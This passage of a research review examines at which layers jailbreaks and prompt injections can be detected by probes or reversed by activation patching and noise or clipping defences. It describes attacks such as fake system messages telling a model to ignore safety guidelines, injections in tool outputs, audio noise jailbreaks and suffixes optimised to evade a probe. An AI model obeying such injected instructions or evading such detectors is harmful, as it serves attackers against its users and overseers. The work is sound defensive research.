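| 69% | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| 82% | 0.842 | 0.711 | 0.689 |
| 97% | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.553 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal is strongest between roughly 50 and 85 percent of depth. Their strongest example is Gemma, where the AUROC fell from 0.796 at 68 percent of depth to 0.458, slightly worse than chance, at the final layer. In Qwen, it fell by only 0.009 between 69 percent of depth and the final layer.

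Other features of the same entropies peak elsewhere. In Llama, monotonicity had an AUROC of 0.931 at 12 percent of depth, nearly as high as the 0.941 at 69 percent. The plain average of the entropy was best near the end, with its AUROC rising from 0.663 at 69 percent of depth to 0.912 at 97 percent. So only some features peak in the middle, and that peak doesn't show that the final layers lose information about harm.

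The study's choice of prompts and models limits what it can show about jailbreaks. Its "jailbreaks" are mostly plain harmful requests from AdvBench and similar collections, and Nikolenko and colleagues didn't check whether the models complied. Two of the three models, Llama and Gemma, were base models, which lack the later training that teaches a chat model to refuse. An attack overriding a trained refusal therefore can't explain Gemma's late fall.

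Surface differences between the datasets may explain much of the signal. At layer 0 of Llama, the highest entropy in the prompt already had an AUROC of 0.930. A longer prompt has more chances to contain a high value, and the study has no length-only baseline. When the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench, where they are worded to resemble harmful ones, the AUROC of monotonicity dropped from 0.94 to 0.35 in both Llama and Qwen. One of these prompts is a request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that the signal reflects how a prompt is composed, not whether it is harmful.

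### Why the curves have different shapes

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fitted a new direction v_l at each layer to best separate harmful from harmless prompts relative to the spread within each group, then measured the cosine between this direction and the last token's state. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the cosine for harmful prompts was near zero up to about layer 8, rose through the middle layers and ended above 0.4. For harmless prompts, it stayed around zero.

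The cosine can rise without making detection easier, because the spread within each group may grow too. F1 scores improved much less than the cosine did. A detector using only the first third of Llama's layers scored 80.4 out of 100, compared with 84.2 for the middle third, 84.9 for the last third and 86.3 for all layers. With random directions instead of fitted ones, it still scored 77.2.

Jailbreaks crossed the study's detection threshold at layer 7 on average, and direct harmful requests only at layer 14. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the strong signal for jailbreaks to the gradual way these prompts reveal their intent, but that would more naturally produce a late crossing. The early crossing fits better with a probe that recognises the unusual wording around the harmful request.

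In a LessWrong post, Hoffend (2025) found that the signal for jailbreaks falls sharply in the late layers of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. The experiment used 300 sets of three prompts: a base prompt, a variant and a harmless paraphrase of the base. The signal is the cosine distance from the base to the variant minus the distance from the base to the paraphrase. For ordinary harmful variants, it peaked at layers 75 to 77 and then fell by 6 to 13 percent. For jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66, still more than four-fifths of the way through the model, and then fell by 51 percent.

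The two groups compare different things, though. For ordinary requests, the base prompt is harmless and the variant is harmful. In the sample jailbreak, the base is a question about how to break into a car, and the variant is the same question after a fake system message that says to ignore safety guidelines. The signal in the jailbreak case therefore measures the effect of the fake system message, and it could fade near the output simply because the model is about to answer both prompts in the same way. Hoffend notes that the experiment lacks a control with harmless requests in the same format, such as a fake system message followed by a question about baking bread.

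In *EEG-Defender*, Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) plotted a model's internal states for 60 harmless prompts, 60 harmful prompts and 60 successful jailbreaks. At layer 6 the jailbreaks lay near the harmful prompts, but by layers 28 and 32 they had moved towards the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues then trained classifiers on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts that the model had refused. These classifiers recognised more than 80 percent of successful jailbreaks up to layer 12, but did much worse in later layers.

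| Study | What the curve compares | Where it reads the state | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sexual prompts and home scenes, with a probe | Last token | High from the first layers on |
| Nikolenko and colleagues | Harmful and harmless requests, by entropy trend | Every token | Highest at 54 to 81 percent of depth |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Harmful and harmless prompts, by cosine with a refitted direction | Last token | Rises |
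| Hoffend | Base prompt and variant, by distance | A space added after the prompt | Late peak, then a fall of half for jailbreaks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Jailbreaks with refused and harmless prompts, by classifier | Where the model is about to write its first token | High early, lower late |

Several of these results can hold in the same model. Suppose the state has two relevant coordinates. The first is 1 if the topic is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The second is large only if the model is about to refuse, and it builds up in the later layers.

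| Prompt | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Harmful, refused | (1, 0.2) | (1, 3) |
| Jailbreak, answered | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the early layer, the jailbreak is 0.2 away from the refused prompt and 1 away from the harmless one. In the late layer, these distances are 3 and 1, so the jailbreak is nearer the harmless prompt. The jailbreak's state hasn't changed, and its topic is as readable as before. If the natural spread is equal in both coordinates, a late probe trained only on harmless and refused prompts relies mainly on the second coordinate and misses the jailbreak, while an early probe trained on the same prompts catches it. If the training data also includes jailbreaks, a late probe can learn to use the first coordinate instead.

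This would explain why the classifiers of Zhao and colleagues, trained on refused prompts and tested on prompts the model had answered, failed in late layers. It would also explain why Liu and colleagues' probes in deep layers, trained on unaltered prompts, missed many prompts with a prefix. Mohammad and Bayazıt included jailbreaks in their training data and got good results from late layers. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm the explanation. A direct test would be to train probes on the same layers of one model, with and without jailbreaks in the training data.

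### Recognising a harmful prompt and refusing it

The jailbreak in this example succeeds even though the model's state still contains the harmful topic. Liu and colleagues argue that this is common and call it a recognition–enforcement gap. When they wrapped harmful requests in new contexts, refusals fell by 41 percent, but the performance of mid-layer probes fell by only 6 percent. They also report that probes on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 91 percent of the prompts in a jailbreak collection. The 91 percent figure is weak evidence, because Sentinel also flagged most of the harmless texts in Labelled.

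Zhou and colleagues found that probes distinguished malicious from normal questions about as well in base models as in chat models, so a model can represent the difference without having learned to refuse. They propose that refusal training connects this difference in the early layers to the start of a refusal through the middle layers, and that jailbreaks break the connection. Their probes could also distinguish jailbreaks, plain malicious questions and normal questions with about 99 percent accuracy by layer 5. However, the training and test jailbreaks came from the same three attack methods, so the probes may have learned to detect those methods rather than jailbreaks in general.

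"Recognition" can overstate what a probe measures. A jailbreak wrapper usually leaves the harmful request in the prompt, so a probe that responds to words such as "bomb" would still work even if the model didn't use those words to decide whether to refuse. The model's hidden state also contains a lot of information that may not affect that decision, such as the language of the prompt. Only a causal test, such as activation patching, can show whether the model uses the information a probe detects.

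### Harm or style

Wang and colleagues tested what probes learn by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content in malicious requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the original requests, correctly classified only 21 percent of the cleaned AdvBench requests as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned requests, the probe classified 96 percent correctly. It had evidently learned the typical phrasing of the harmful dataset. Probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest, which only sound dangerous.

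Choosing another layer didn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one harmful dataset and tested them on AdvBench. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench's harmful prompts that the probes recognised.

| Layer | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.0 | 23.3 | 32.5 |
| Middle | 38.4 | 31.7 | 46.0 |
| Last | 34.2 | 41.7 | 43.4 |

On new prompts from the training datasets, all of these probes had an accuracy above 94 percent. The models themselves did much better than the probes on AdvBench, correctly classifying more than 99 percent of its requests when Wang and colleagues asked them whether each prompt was safe. A probe may therefore fail at a layer even if the model has the information, and it may also detect information that the model doesn't use.

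More varied training data seems to help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on 13 datasets, each time leaving one out for testing. On held-out datasets such as HarmBench, a basic probe on Llama 3.1 8B still had an AUROC of about 0.8. This is less alarming than the accuracies that Wang and colleagues measured, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a decision threshold that is wrong for a new dataset lowers accuracy but doesn't affect AUROC.

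David and Fomin also made the state easier to read by adding a short instruction after the user's text that asks the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. Reading the state at the end of this instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 points in Gemma 4 12B. Asking the model to classify the input as A or B, without explaining the labels, helped almost as much, with gains of 3.6 and 2.7 points. An instruction just to read the message carefully had little effect on average. Because the meaningless labels worked so well, David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness as such.

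For Gemma, the gain was nearly the same at layer 40 as at layer 47. How well a probe works at a given depth therefore also depends on the text just before the position it reads, which a developer can choose. A curve measured without an instruction there can't show which layer is best for a detector that uses one.

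## Where changing an internal state stops an attack

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the state at one layer during a run and checking whether the model still does what the attacker wants. A layer has high causal leverage if this often changes the model's behaviour. Experiments have found the highest leverage in late layers for some attacks and in early layers for others, and part of the difference seems to come from which tokens the researchers changed.

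### Swapping states between two runs

Activation patching is the usual method for finding where changing an internal state stops an attack. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running the model on one prompt and saving its internal states. The model then runs on a second prompt, with one state overwritten by the saved one before the remaining layers finish. If a state from "The Louvre is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", that state carried information about the landmark.

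Patching a clean state into an attacked run tests whether that state is enough to stop the attack. Patching an attacked state into a clean run tests whether the clean state was necessary for normal behaviour. The answers can differ. For example, if a model refuses only when two components both detect harm, and a jailbreak suppresses both, restoring one doesn't bring the refusal back, even though suppressing either one in a clean run would remove it.

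A successful patch at a late layer also doesn't show that the important computation happened there, because the saved state already contains the results of all earlier layers.

Many studies count only whether the behaviour changed, which can make a gradual effect look sudden. Suppose a model complies whenever an internal score is above 0, and an attack has raised the score to 5. A patch that lowers the score by 4 never stops the attack, but one that lowers it by 6 always does, so making the patch one and a half times as strong raises its success rate from 0 to 100 percent. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for exploring a model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and patching method can change which parts of a model appear to matter.

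Patching also needs controls, because any large enough change to a model's internal state can disrupt its output. A common control is to shift the state by the same distance in a random direction.

### Reversing a prompt injection

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, patched five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They told each model to act as a customer service agent for a fictional company, AcmeCorp, and to answer only questions about its products. Some of the prompt injections they used as attacks openly told the model to ignore its instructions, and others hid the new instruction in a story. Whenever a model complied with an attack, they repeated the run but replaced the state of the prompt's last token at one layer with the average state from runs in which the model had resisted.

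In the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, the patch had little effect up to layer 18. The reversal rate, the share of compliant runs that turned into resistance, then rose sharply and peaked at about 90 percent at layer 24. Across the models, the peak lay between 63 and 91 percent of depth. In the AcmeCorp setting, patching at the peak layer reversed 77 to 92 percent of cases.

The table gives reversal rates in Qwen3-4B as percentages. The second column uses injections from two varied public collections. The last two columns use attack texts from BIPIA, another public collection, one with the resistant average and the other with a random shift of the same length.

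| Layer | AcmeCorp attacks | Varied public prompts | BIPIA, resistant average | BIPIA, random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 3.3 | 30.4 | 34.8 |
| 24 | 90.5 | 12.2 | 69.6 | 13.0 |
| 28 | 89.3 | 10.0 | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| 32 | 85.7 | 10.0 | 65.2 | 43.5 |
| 36 | 88.1 | 10.0 | 60.9 | 60.9 |

At layer 24, the resistant average reversed 70 percent of the BIPIA attacks, while the random shift reversed only 13 percent. At layer 36, both reversed attacks at the same high rate, so the rate there reflects general disruption. The BIPIA figures come from only 23 compliant runs, but the two rates also converge in a fourth collection, which has 44.

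A patch at layer 36 is also very limited. No layers remain after it, so it works only by changing the first token of the answer, which can be enough to start a refusal.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether the effect came from differences between the prompts. They used prompts that the model sometimes complied with and sometimes resisted across repeated runs. Patching in the average state from resistant runs at layer 24 raised the probability of resistance from 0.57 to 0.93. The average from compliant runs left it at 0.54, and a random shift lowered it to 0.15. No patch at layer 16 or earlier changed this probability by more than 0.09.

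Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't locate where models decide to break the rules. Replacing only what attention added at layer 24 reversed 21 percent of cases, and replacing only what the feed-forward part added reversed the same share. Most of the effect therefore comes from what earlier layers had already written into the residual stream. Wen and colleagues call layer 24 a leverage point rather than the place where the model computes its choice.

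A corrector there could be small. Keeping only the part of the shift along eight of 2,560 directions still reversed 81 percent of cases. In a slightly different test, eight learned directions reversed 86 percent, compared with 38 percent for eight random ones.

### The largest difference and the best detector

The experiment also lets us directly compare the size of a perturbation with how well a probe can detect it. In Qwen3-4B, the distance between the average attacked and benign states grew from layer 1 to layer 35. If a larger distance made detection easier, a detector should work best near the last layer.

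Wen and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate the injections from 100 benign questions with deliberately similar vocabulary. They report results for three layers, where recall is the share of attacks the classifier caught when the attacker had swapped letters for digits, as in "1nj3ct".

| Layer | Reversal rate, AcmeCorp (percent) | AUROC | Recall with swapped letters (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
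| 1 | 3.6 | 0.888 | 13.3 |
| 24 | 90.5 | 0.993 | 100 |
| 36 | 88.1 | 0.892 | 100 |

Detection was better at layer 24 than at layer 36, even though the distance kept growing for another eleven layers. One would expect this if the natural variation among prompts also grew. The distances are absolute, so part of their growth may come from the residual stream's increasing norm.

With results for only three layers, we can't tell whether layer 24 is better than layer 20 or 28. The test with swapped letters is evidence against layer 1 but doesn't show which of the other two is better. On an easier test, where the benign questions are ordinary ones, even layer 1 has an AUROC of 1.00.

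Wen and colleagues predicted that detection would be best where causal leverage peaks, and they treat the result as confirmation. The table supports this less clearly than they suggest. Layers 1 and 36 have almost the same AUROC, although patching at layer 1 does almost nothing and patching at layer 36 reverses most attacks. The prediction fits the table better if leverage means patching's advantage over a random shift, because that advantage had disappeared by layer 36 in the BIPIA test.

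Their explanation is that layer 24 encodes the model's decision to comply, however the attacker spells the request. But the model complied with only 28 percent of the injections, and the detector had to flag the other 72 percent too. A signal that appears only when the model is about to comply would be absent from those. The layer may instead represent a conflict between the user's request and the assigned role, which would be present whether or not the model complies.

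The detector was also vulnerable to an attacker who knew about it. Wen and colleagues optimised a suffix to lower the detector's score at layer 24 while keeping the model compliant. With a threshold that flags 5 percent of benign prompts, recall fell from 1.00 to 0.48. A separate text classifier, which had been much worse on ordinary injections, fell only from 0.63 to 0.60 against the same suffix. The attack had not targeted the text classifier, so the smaller drop doesn't mean it is more robust.

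### Where the effect carries over and where it fades

The late rise also appeared with other kinds of injection. At layer 1, the distance between the states for attacks hidden in stories and those for open attacks was eight to nine times the distance between the states for open attacks the model complied with and those it resisted. Yet at layer 30, using the average state from resisted open attacks reversed 96.5 percent of the hidden attacks. The average from benign prompts reversed 42 percent, and a random shift reversed none. The same correction therefore worked on both kinds of attack despite the large difference between them.

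Adding an optimised suffix didn't change the layers over which the patch's reversal rate rises either. Among the compliant cases with a suffix, patching at layer 16 reversed 32 percent and patching at layer 24 reversed all of them. However, the suffix had lowered the model's compliance from 28 to 10 percent, so this didn't test the patch against a stronger attack.

On the varied public prompts, the peak reversal rate was 12 percent (11 of 90 cases), and changing the state at each of the layers after the peak reversed 9. These results support a late region but are weak evidence for the exact peak. Wen and colleagues had computed the resistant average from the same collections, so mismatched prompts don't explain the low rate. The average from AcmeCorp prompts did better, at 19 percent. Wen and colleagues suggest that varied wording makes the difference between complying and resisting less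 consistent from prompt to prompt.

The choice of average mattered even more for indirect injections, which an attacker places in a document that the model retrieves. In a test with 300 topics, the average from resisted indirect injections reversed 43 percent of cases at the last layer, the same as a random shift. In a smaller test, the average from direct injections reversed 95.5 percent of 44 cases at layer 24. A guard that uses such an average would have to separate the difference between complying and resisting from differences in topic.

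The effect was much weaker when Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, peaking at 21 percent at layer 31. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Its peak was 6 percent, compared with 4 percent for a random shift.

Changing an internal state also failed to stop attacks on agents, where an injection can do the most damage because the model can act on it with tools. Wen and colleagues put injections into the outputs of tools that Mistral-7B used, then patched the model's internal state at either the last prompt token or the token where it committed to the attacker's action. Neither patch worked better than a random shift at any layer. In one of the two benchmarks, for example, patching the commitment token at layer 16 reversed 28 percent of cases, while a random shift reversed 31 percent. A probe still identified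 the injected tool outputs perfectly from the first layer onwards.

### Restoring a refusal from early layers

Kumar and Ahuja found that very small changes in early layers can stop a jailbreak (*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, 2026). Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a successful jailbreak of the same request. It then looks for the fewest changes to the model's internal states on the jailbreak prompt that make it refuse again.

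Each change affects one token along one direction. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe internal states as combinations of a few interpretable directions out of a large set. If v is such a direction with length 1, h the token's state in the jailbreak and h₀ the state of a matching token in the refused request, the patched state is

h̃ = h − v(vᵀh) + v(vᵀh₀)

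This replaces the component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. LOCA uses derivatives to estimate which token and direction to change to bring the next-token probabilities closest to those for the refused request. It makes that change, recomputes the estimates and repeats, for up to 20 changes.

In Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes were enough on average. The other models needed changes at later layers.

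| Model | Number of layers | Refusal returns from about layer | Approximate depth | Average changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 7 | 22% | 6–8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 10 | 38% | 12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 36 | 58% | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 22 | 61% | 10 |

The early success in Llama is less surprising given how LOCA chooses its changes. For each prompt, it searches for the changes with the strongest estimated effect on the output, much as an attacker uses derivatives to choose tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues made one fixed change without a search. LOCA shows that an early change can be enough to restore refusal, but a guard would have to find that change without access to the refused version of the request.

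The search matters more than the exact source of the replacement. Kumar and Ahuja got similar results when they matched the words of the two prompts at random, so the patches can't depend on restoring the meaning of particular words. Two earlier methods, which averaged derivatives over all tokens and chose all the changes at once, usually failed even with 20 changes.

A much smaller experiment suggests that choosing which features to change by how much a jailbreak increases their activation doesn't work well. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) set to zero the three features in Llama 2 7B whose activation had increased most. This restored refusal in none of four successful jailbreaks. The features that change most may not be the ones that most affect the answer. However, four cases are very few, and the two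 methods also differ in other ways, including the number of changes.

LOCA's success rate also depends on a shortcut, since Kumar and Ahuja counted a refusal as restored if the answer began with the same token as the original refusal. In 10 percent of the eligible Llama pairs, the refusal and the jailbroken answer already began with the same word. One jailbreak, for example, made a model write "I cannot fulfill your request" and then a second answer that complied. Kumar and Ahuja therefore also had a classifier judge complete answers to 50 jailbreaks in Llama, and LOCA again did better than the two earlier methods.

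### An audio attack that works only near the entrance

In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a curve that runs opposite to the one for prompt injection. They studied Qwen2-Audio, which converts a recording into a series of vectors and passes them to a 32-layer language model, the decoder. The attack adds faint noise to a spoken harmful request so that the model answers it.

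Removing one frequency band from the noise usually stopped the attack. To try to restore it, Chen and colleagues saved the states at all the audio positions from a successful attack and inserted them, at one layer, into the run with the weakened noise. Inserting them at the decoder's entrance restored the attack for 10 of 12 recordings. At layer 8 it worked for 8 or 9, depending on whether they adjusted the length of the inserted vectors. At layer 12 it worked for 4, at layer 16 for 1, and from layer 18 to layer 30 for none.

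Zero successes in 12 recordings is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 percent. A control that used a different frequency band gave a similar curve, so the early success isn't specific to the band that mattered most. This test inserts an attack instead of removing one, so it doesn't show where a correction would work.

Chen and colleagues point out that the positions after the audio have already processed the weakened recording in the lower layers, and that patching the audio positions in later layers doesn't undo this. They therefore don't conclude that the jailbreak is located in the early layers.

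### Does token position explain the difference?

The same reasoning could explain the late rise in the prompt-injection study, though none of the studies tested this directly. Suppose the attack initially affects only the attacker's tokens, and at layer 18 attention copies its effect to the last token, from which the model writes its answer. Whether a patch works would then depend on which tokens it covers.

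| Patched tokens | Patch before layer 18 | Patch after layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Fails, because attention copies the attack in again | Works |
| Attacker's tokens | Works | Fails, because the last token already carries the attack |
| Both | Works | Works, at least for the start of the answer |

Two patching results are consistent with this. Patching the last token in Qwen3-4B started to work at layer 19, just past the middle of the network. Patching the audio positions in Qwen2-Audio had almost stopped working by layer 16, halfway through. The models and attacks differ, so the similar depths could be a coincidence.

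LOCA gives better evidence because it could select from all the tokens of the user's request and the fixed tokens that the chat format adds after it. In Llama, it mostly selected request tokens at layer 3. At layer 7 it selected neither group much more often than the other, and by layer 15 it selected the format tokens more often. Kumar and Ahuja saw a similar shift in Gemma 2. So in deeper layers, the most effective place for a correction was closer to the end of the prompt, as the explanation predicts.

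*Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how audio models respond to tone of voice, partly supports this. It reports that in a Qwen model, patching the position where the model answers had almost no effect at layer 1 but changed the output at layer 26. Patching all positions at layer 26 sometimes moved the output in the wrong direction. The simple picture can't explain this, because under it patching more positions should work at least as well.

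*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that restoring benign activations in a single attention head at layer 14 of Qwen2-Audio made harmful answers less frequent. Chen and colleagues' patches to the audio positions had already become unreliable by that depth. A patch to an attention head could still work there if it intercepted information that attention was moving to later tokens. However, the result is exploratory and concerns a different audio attack.

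The strictest form of the explanation is wrong. Probes that read only the last token can detect harmful prompts after about the first layer, so some information reaches that token almost immediately. The important factor may be that attention keeps adding more. If the attacker's tokens remain unchanged, later layers can rebuild what an early patch to the last token removed.

This version would also explain why the patch worked so poorly with reasoning and in agents. The patch changes one position in the prompt, but each token the model writes afterwards can attend to the attacker's text again. The first few words may settle the outcome of a short answer, but during a long chain of reasoning the model has many more opportunities to pick up the injected instruction. Wen and colleagues similarly suggest that compliance spreads over the generated tokens.

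Token position can't explain everything, because LOCA could patch the attacker's tokens in every model and still needed layer 36 in Gemma 3. Perhaps Gemma 3 spreads the relevant information over more than 20 combinations of token and direction in its early layers. The tools may also be a cause, since the sparse autoencoders for Gemma came from the base model, before it had learned to refuse, and LOCA's derivative-based estimates were least accurate in the earliest layer tested in Llama. Patching the last token, the attacker's tokens, and both together at every layer of a single model would separate these possibilities.

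### Restoring a state is easier than learning to repair it

Patching has an unrealistic advantage over a guard because it uses a state from a run in which the model behaved well, while a guard must work out the correction from the altered input alone. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, compared the two approaches in models solving arithmetic problems with typos and similar errors.

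In Llama 3 8B, the difference between the clean and altered states grew with depth, but patching in clean states worked best at layer 1 and had lost its advantage after layer 8. Across the layers, the size of the difference and the success of patching had a rank correlation of −0.72, so patching again tended to help least where the perturbation was largest. The correlation was −0.88 in Phi-3.5, but that is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the difference in that model as largest near the input and then shrinking.

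The early peak is the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found, and long answers may again be part of the reason. The models wrote out their calculations step by step, and a patch at a late layer leaves the altered states in place in every layer below it, where each new token can attend to them.

Labiosa and colleagues then trained small adapters to correct the errors, usually in five neighbouring layers at a time. The table shows how the adapters changed accuracy on the altered problems, in percentage points.

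| Model | Layers 0–4 | Layers 5–9 | Layers 15–19 | Deepest window | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −3.5 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −4.0 | −3.4 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | −2.7 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Adapters in the early layers, where patching had worked best, made the models worse. The paper's claim that these layers are the most damaging places for an adapter is only roughly true. In Phi-3.5, an adapter in layers 10 to 14 lowered performance by 5.3 points, far more than either of the earlier ones. The deepest adapters did the least harm but barely helped.

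The likely reason is that an adapter also changes inputs that need no correction. When Labiosa and colleagues gave the adapted models clean problems, the internal states differed from the original model's in every layer from the adapter onwards, and the total disturbance was largest for the earliest adapters. The damage was much smaller on multiple-choice questions, which need only a short answer. These experiments used accidental errors rather than attacks, but an early guard that corrects every prompt would have the same problem. It could avoid some of the damage by correcting only the prompts that a detector flags, but it would then miss every attack the detector misses.

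## Defences tried at several layers, and attackers who know the layer

Besides reconstructing the clean state, a guard can stop an attack by adding noise until the model refuses, forcing the internal states into a normal range, skipping layers, or making the model more resistant through training. Researchers who tried these defences at several depths preferred different layers, from the embeddings to the middle of the network. Part of the disagreement comes from how they scaled the disturbances.

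### The same noise at different depths

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, start from the idea that successful jailbreaks are fragile. Attack methods revise a prompt many times before it works, so most similar prompts presumably fail. Their detector runs the model repeatedly, adding different noise to the prompt each time, and classifies the prompt as a jailbreak if the model refuses in any run.

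Lin and colleagues compared noise in the text, in the embeddings and in the internal states of later layers. Noise in the embeddings worked best. In deeper layers, the noise had to be very strong and rarely restored a refusal. They say this is probably because the remaining layers amplify early noise. They thus use perturbation growth to explain where a guard should go, but they did not measure that growth. The norm of the residual stream also grows with depth, so noise of a given size is a smaller share of the state in later layers. This could explain the result even if no layer amplified the noise.

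The experiment in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. They took harmful requests that Vicuna-7B refuses, shifted the last token's state in a random direction, and recorded the distance at which refusals dropped most sharply. This distance was between 10 and 20 at layer 0 and increased with depth. They conclude that the region in which the model recognises harm is smallest in the low layers, which makes those layers the most vulnerable. A residual-stream vector that grows longer with depth would produce the same trend. They also counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so garbled answers may account for some of the drop.

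Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, added a random vector whose entries have the same mean and spread as those of the state. This vector is as long as the state and turns it by about 45 degrees, slightly past the point where the plateau in GPT-2 small ended, although the paper calls such perturbations minor.

With this noise, the models switched from a safe to a harmful answer most often at layer 9 in Llama 3.2 3B, layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 17 in Llama 3.1 8B, all between a third and just over half of the way through. Growth alone would favour the earliest layers, so the case for the embeddings largely disappears when the noise grows with the residual stream. However, Lin and colleagues tried to restore a refusal, while the other two groups tried to remove one, and the most sensitive depth may differ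 between the two tasks.

### How well the defences stop attacks

Lin and colleagues added noise to a token's embedding by adding a number to one randomly chosen entry. Changing 20 entries worked no better than changing one, and the last token was a better target than the most harmful words in the prompt. As they increased the noise, strengths that caused a refusal alternated with strengths that left the answer unchanged, which doesn't fit the simple picture of a plateau with a single edge.

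The detector therefore has to search for useful noise. Lin and colleagues matched successful noisy embeddings to the nearest token in the vocabulary and found the same few tokens repeatedly. In Llama 2, three tokens accounted for about 90 percent of the matches. Much of the useful noise was thus about as large as a token replacement. The search first tries points on the way to these tokens and then random strengths.

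The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. RESTA is a version of SmoothLLM that perturbs embeddings instead of characters, and AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that uses many jailbreak strategies. The last column is a score for answers to ordinary instructions.

| Defence | Location of the noise | PAIR success (percent) | AutoDAN-Turbo success (percent) | Average of five attacks (percent) | Answer quality |
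|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 | 60 | 57 | 68.7 |
| SmoothLLM | Text | 25 | 53 | 44 | 17.2 |
| RESTA | Embeddings | 22 | 49 | 33 | 59.6 |
| Noise search | Embeddings | 4 | 29 | 7 | 68.7 |

Moving the noise from the text to the embeddings lowered average attack success by 11 points and preserved far more of the answer quality. Searching for the right noise lowered attack success by another 26 points, more than the move did. The detector flagged 0 to 2 percent of ordinary instructions, but the test did not include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which noise might more easily cause the model to refuse.

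Gao and colleagues change the internal states directly. Their Activation Boundary Defense replaces an entry x of the state with

x′ = α tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is the average entry at that layer. No entry can end up further than α from the average. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, an entry 0.2 above the average hardly moves, while an entry 4 above it drops to 1.93 above. The formula spares small deviations only if αβ is close to 1, however. The search for good settings started from α = 1 and β = 0.5, which halves them.

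The penalty is there because jailbreaks appeared to leave the region occupied by harmful prompts, most clearly in the low and middle layers. Gao and colleagues plotted more than 30,000 prompts and blame small samples for earlier disagreements about the layers. In the kind of plot that Zhao and colleagues had made with 60 prompts of each type, jailbreaks lay close to harmless prompts at layer 27. With 500 of each type, they lay apart from both harmless and harmful prompts. But like the plots of Llama Guard, even these can fail to show most of a shift.

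An automatic search then selected layers 5 and 12 for the penalty in Vicuna-7B, and layers 2 and 12 in Llama 2. Gao and colleagues take this to confirm that low and middle layers matter most. But it is weak evidence that late layers matter less, because the search began with layers 2 and 12 switched on and its objective rewarded using few layers.

The paper's abstract reports an average success rate of over 98 percent for the defence. In the paper's larger test on AdvBench, the average was 86.5 percent, including plain requests without a jailbreak. The penalty raised the refusal rate from 5 to 98 percent against GCG suffixes and from 28 to 92 percent against PAIR, but only from 2.5 to 21 percent against AutoDAN, which produces readable prompts. On ordinary questions, running time rose by less than 1 percent, and the average quality score was 3.33 out of 5 with the defence and 3.28 without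 it.

Gu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model. They inserted their noise at a layer they had found to be fragile and trained the model to still give its original, safe answer. After 20 training steps, they blended the new weights with the old ones to limit the loss of general ability. The table shows the rate of harmful answers with their noise at the most fragile layer, and the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

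| Model | Most fragile layer, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after (percent) | GSM8K, before and after (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9, then 7 | 60, then 28 | 76, then 75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14, then 19 | 36, then 13 | 91, then 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17, then 14 | 35, then 30 | 82, then 79 |

The training also helped at neighbouring layers, but in each model another layer became the weakest. The benefit for Llama 3.1 8B was slight. Someone who can only enter text can't insert noise at an internal layer, so these rates don't measure how well the training protects against jailbreak prompts.

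### Skipping layers that reveal a jailbreak

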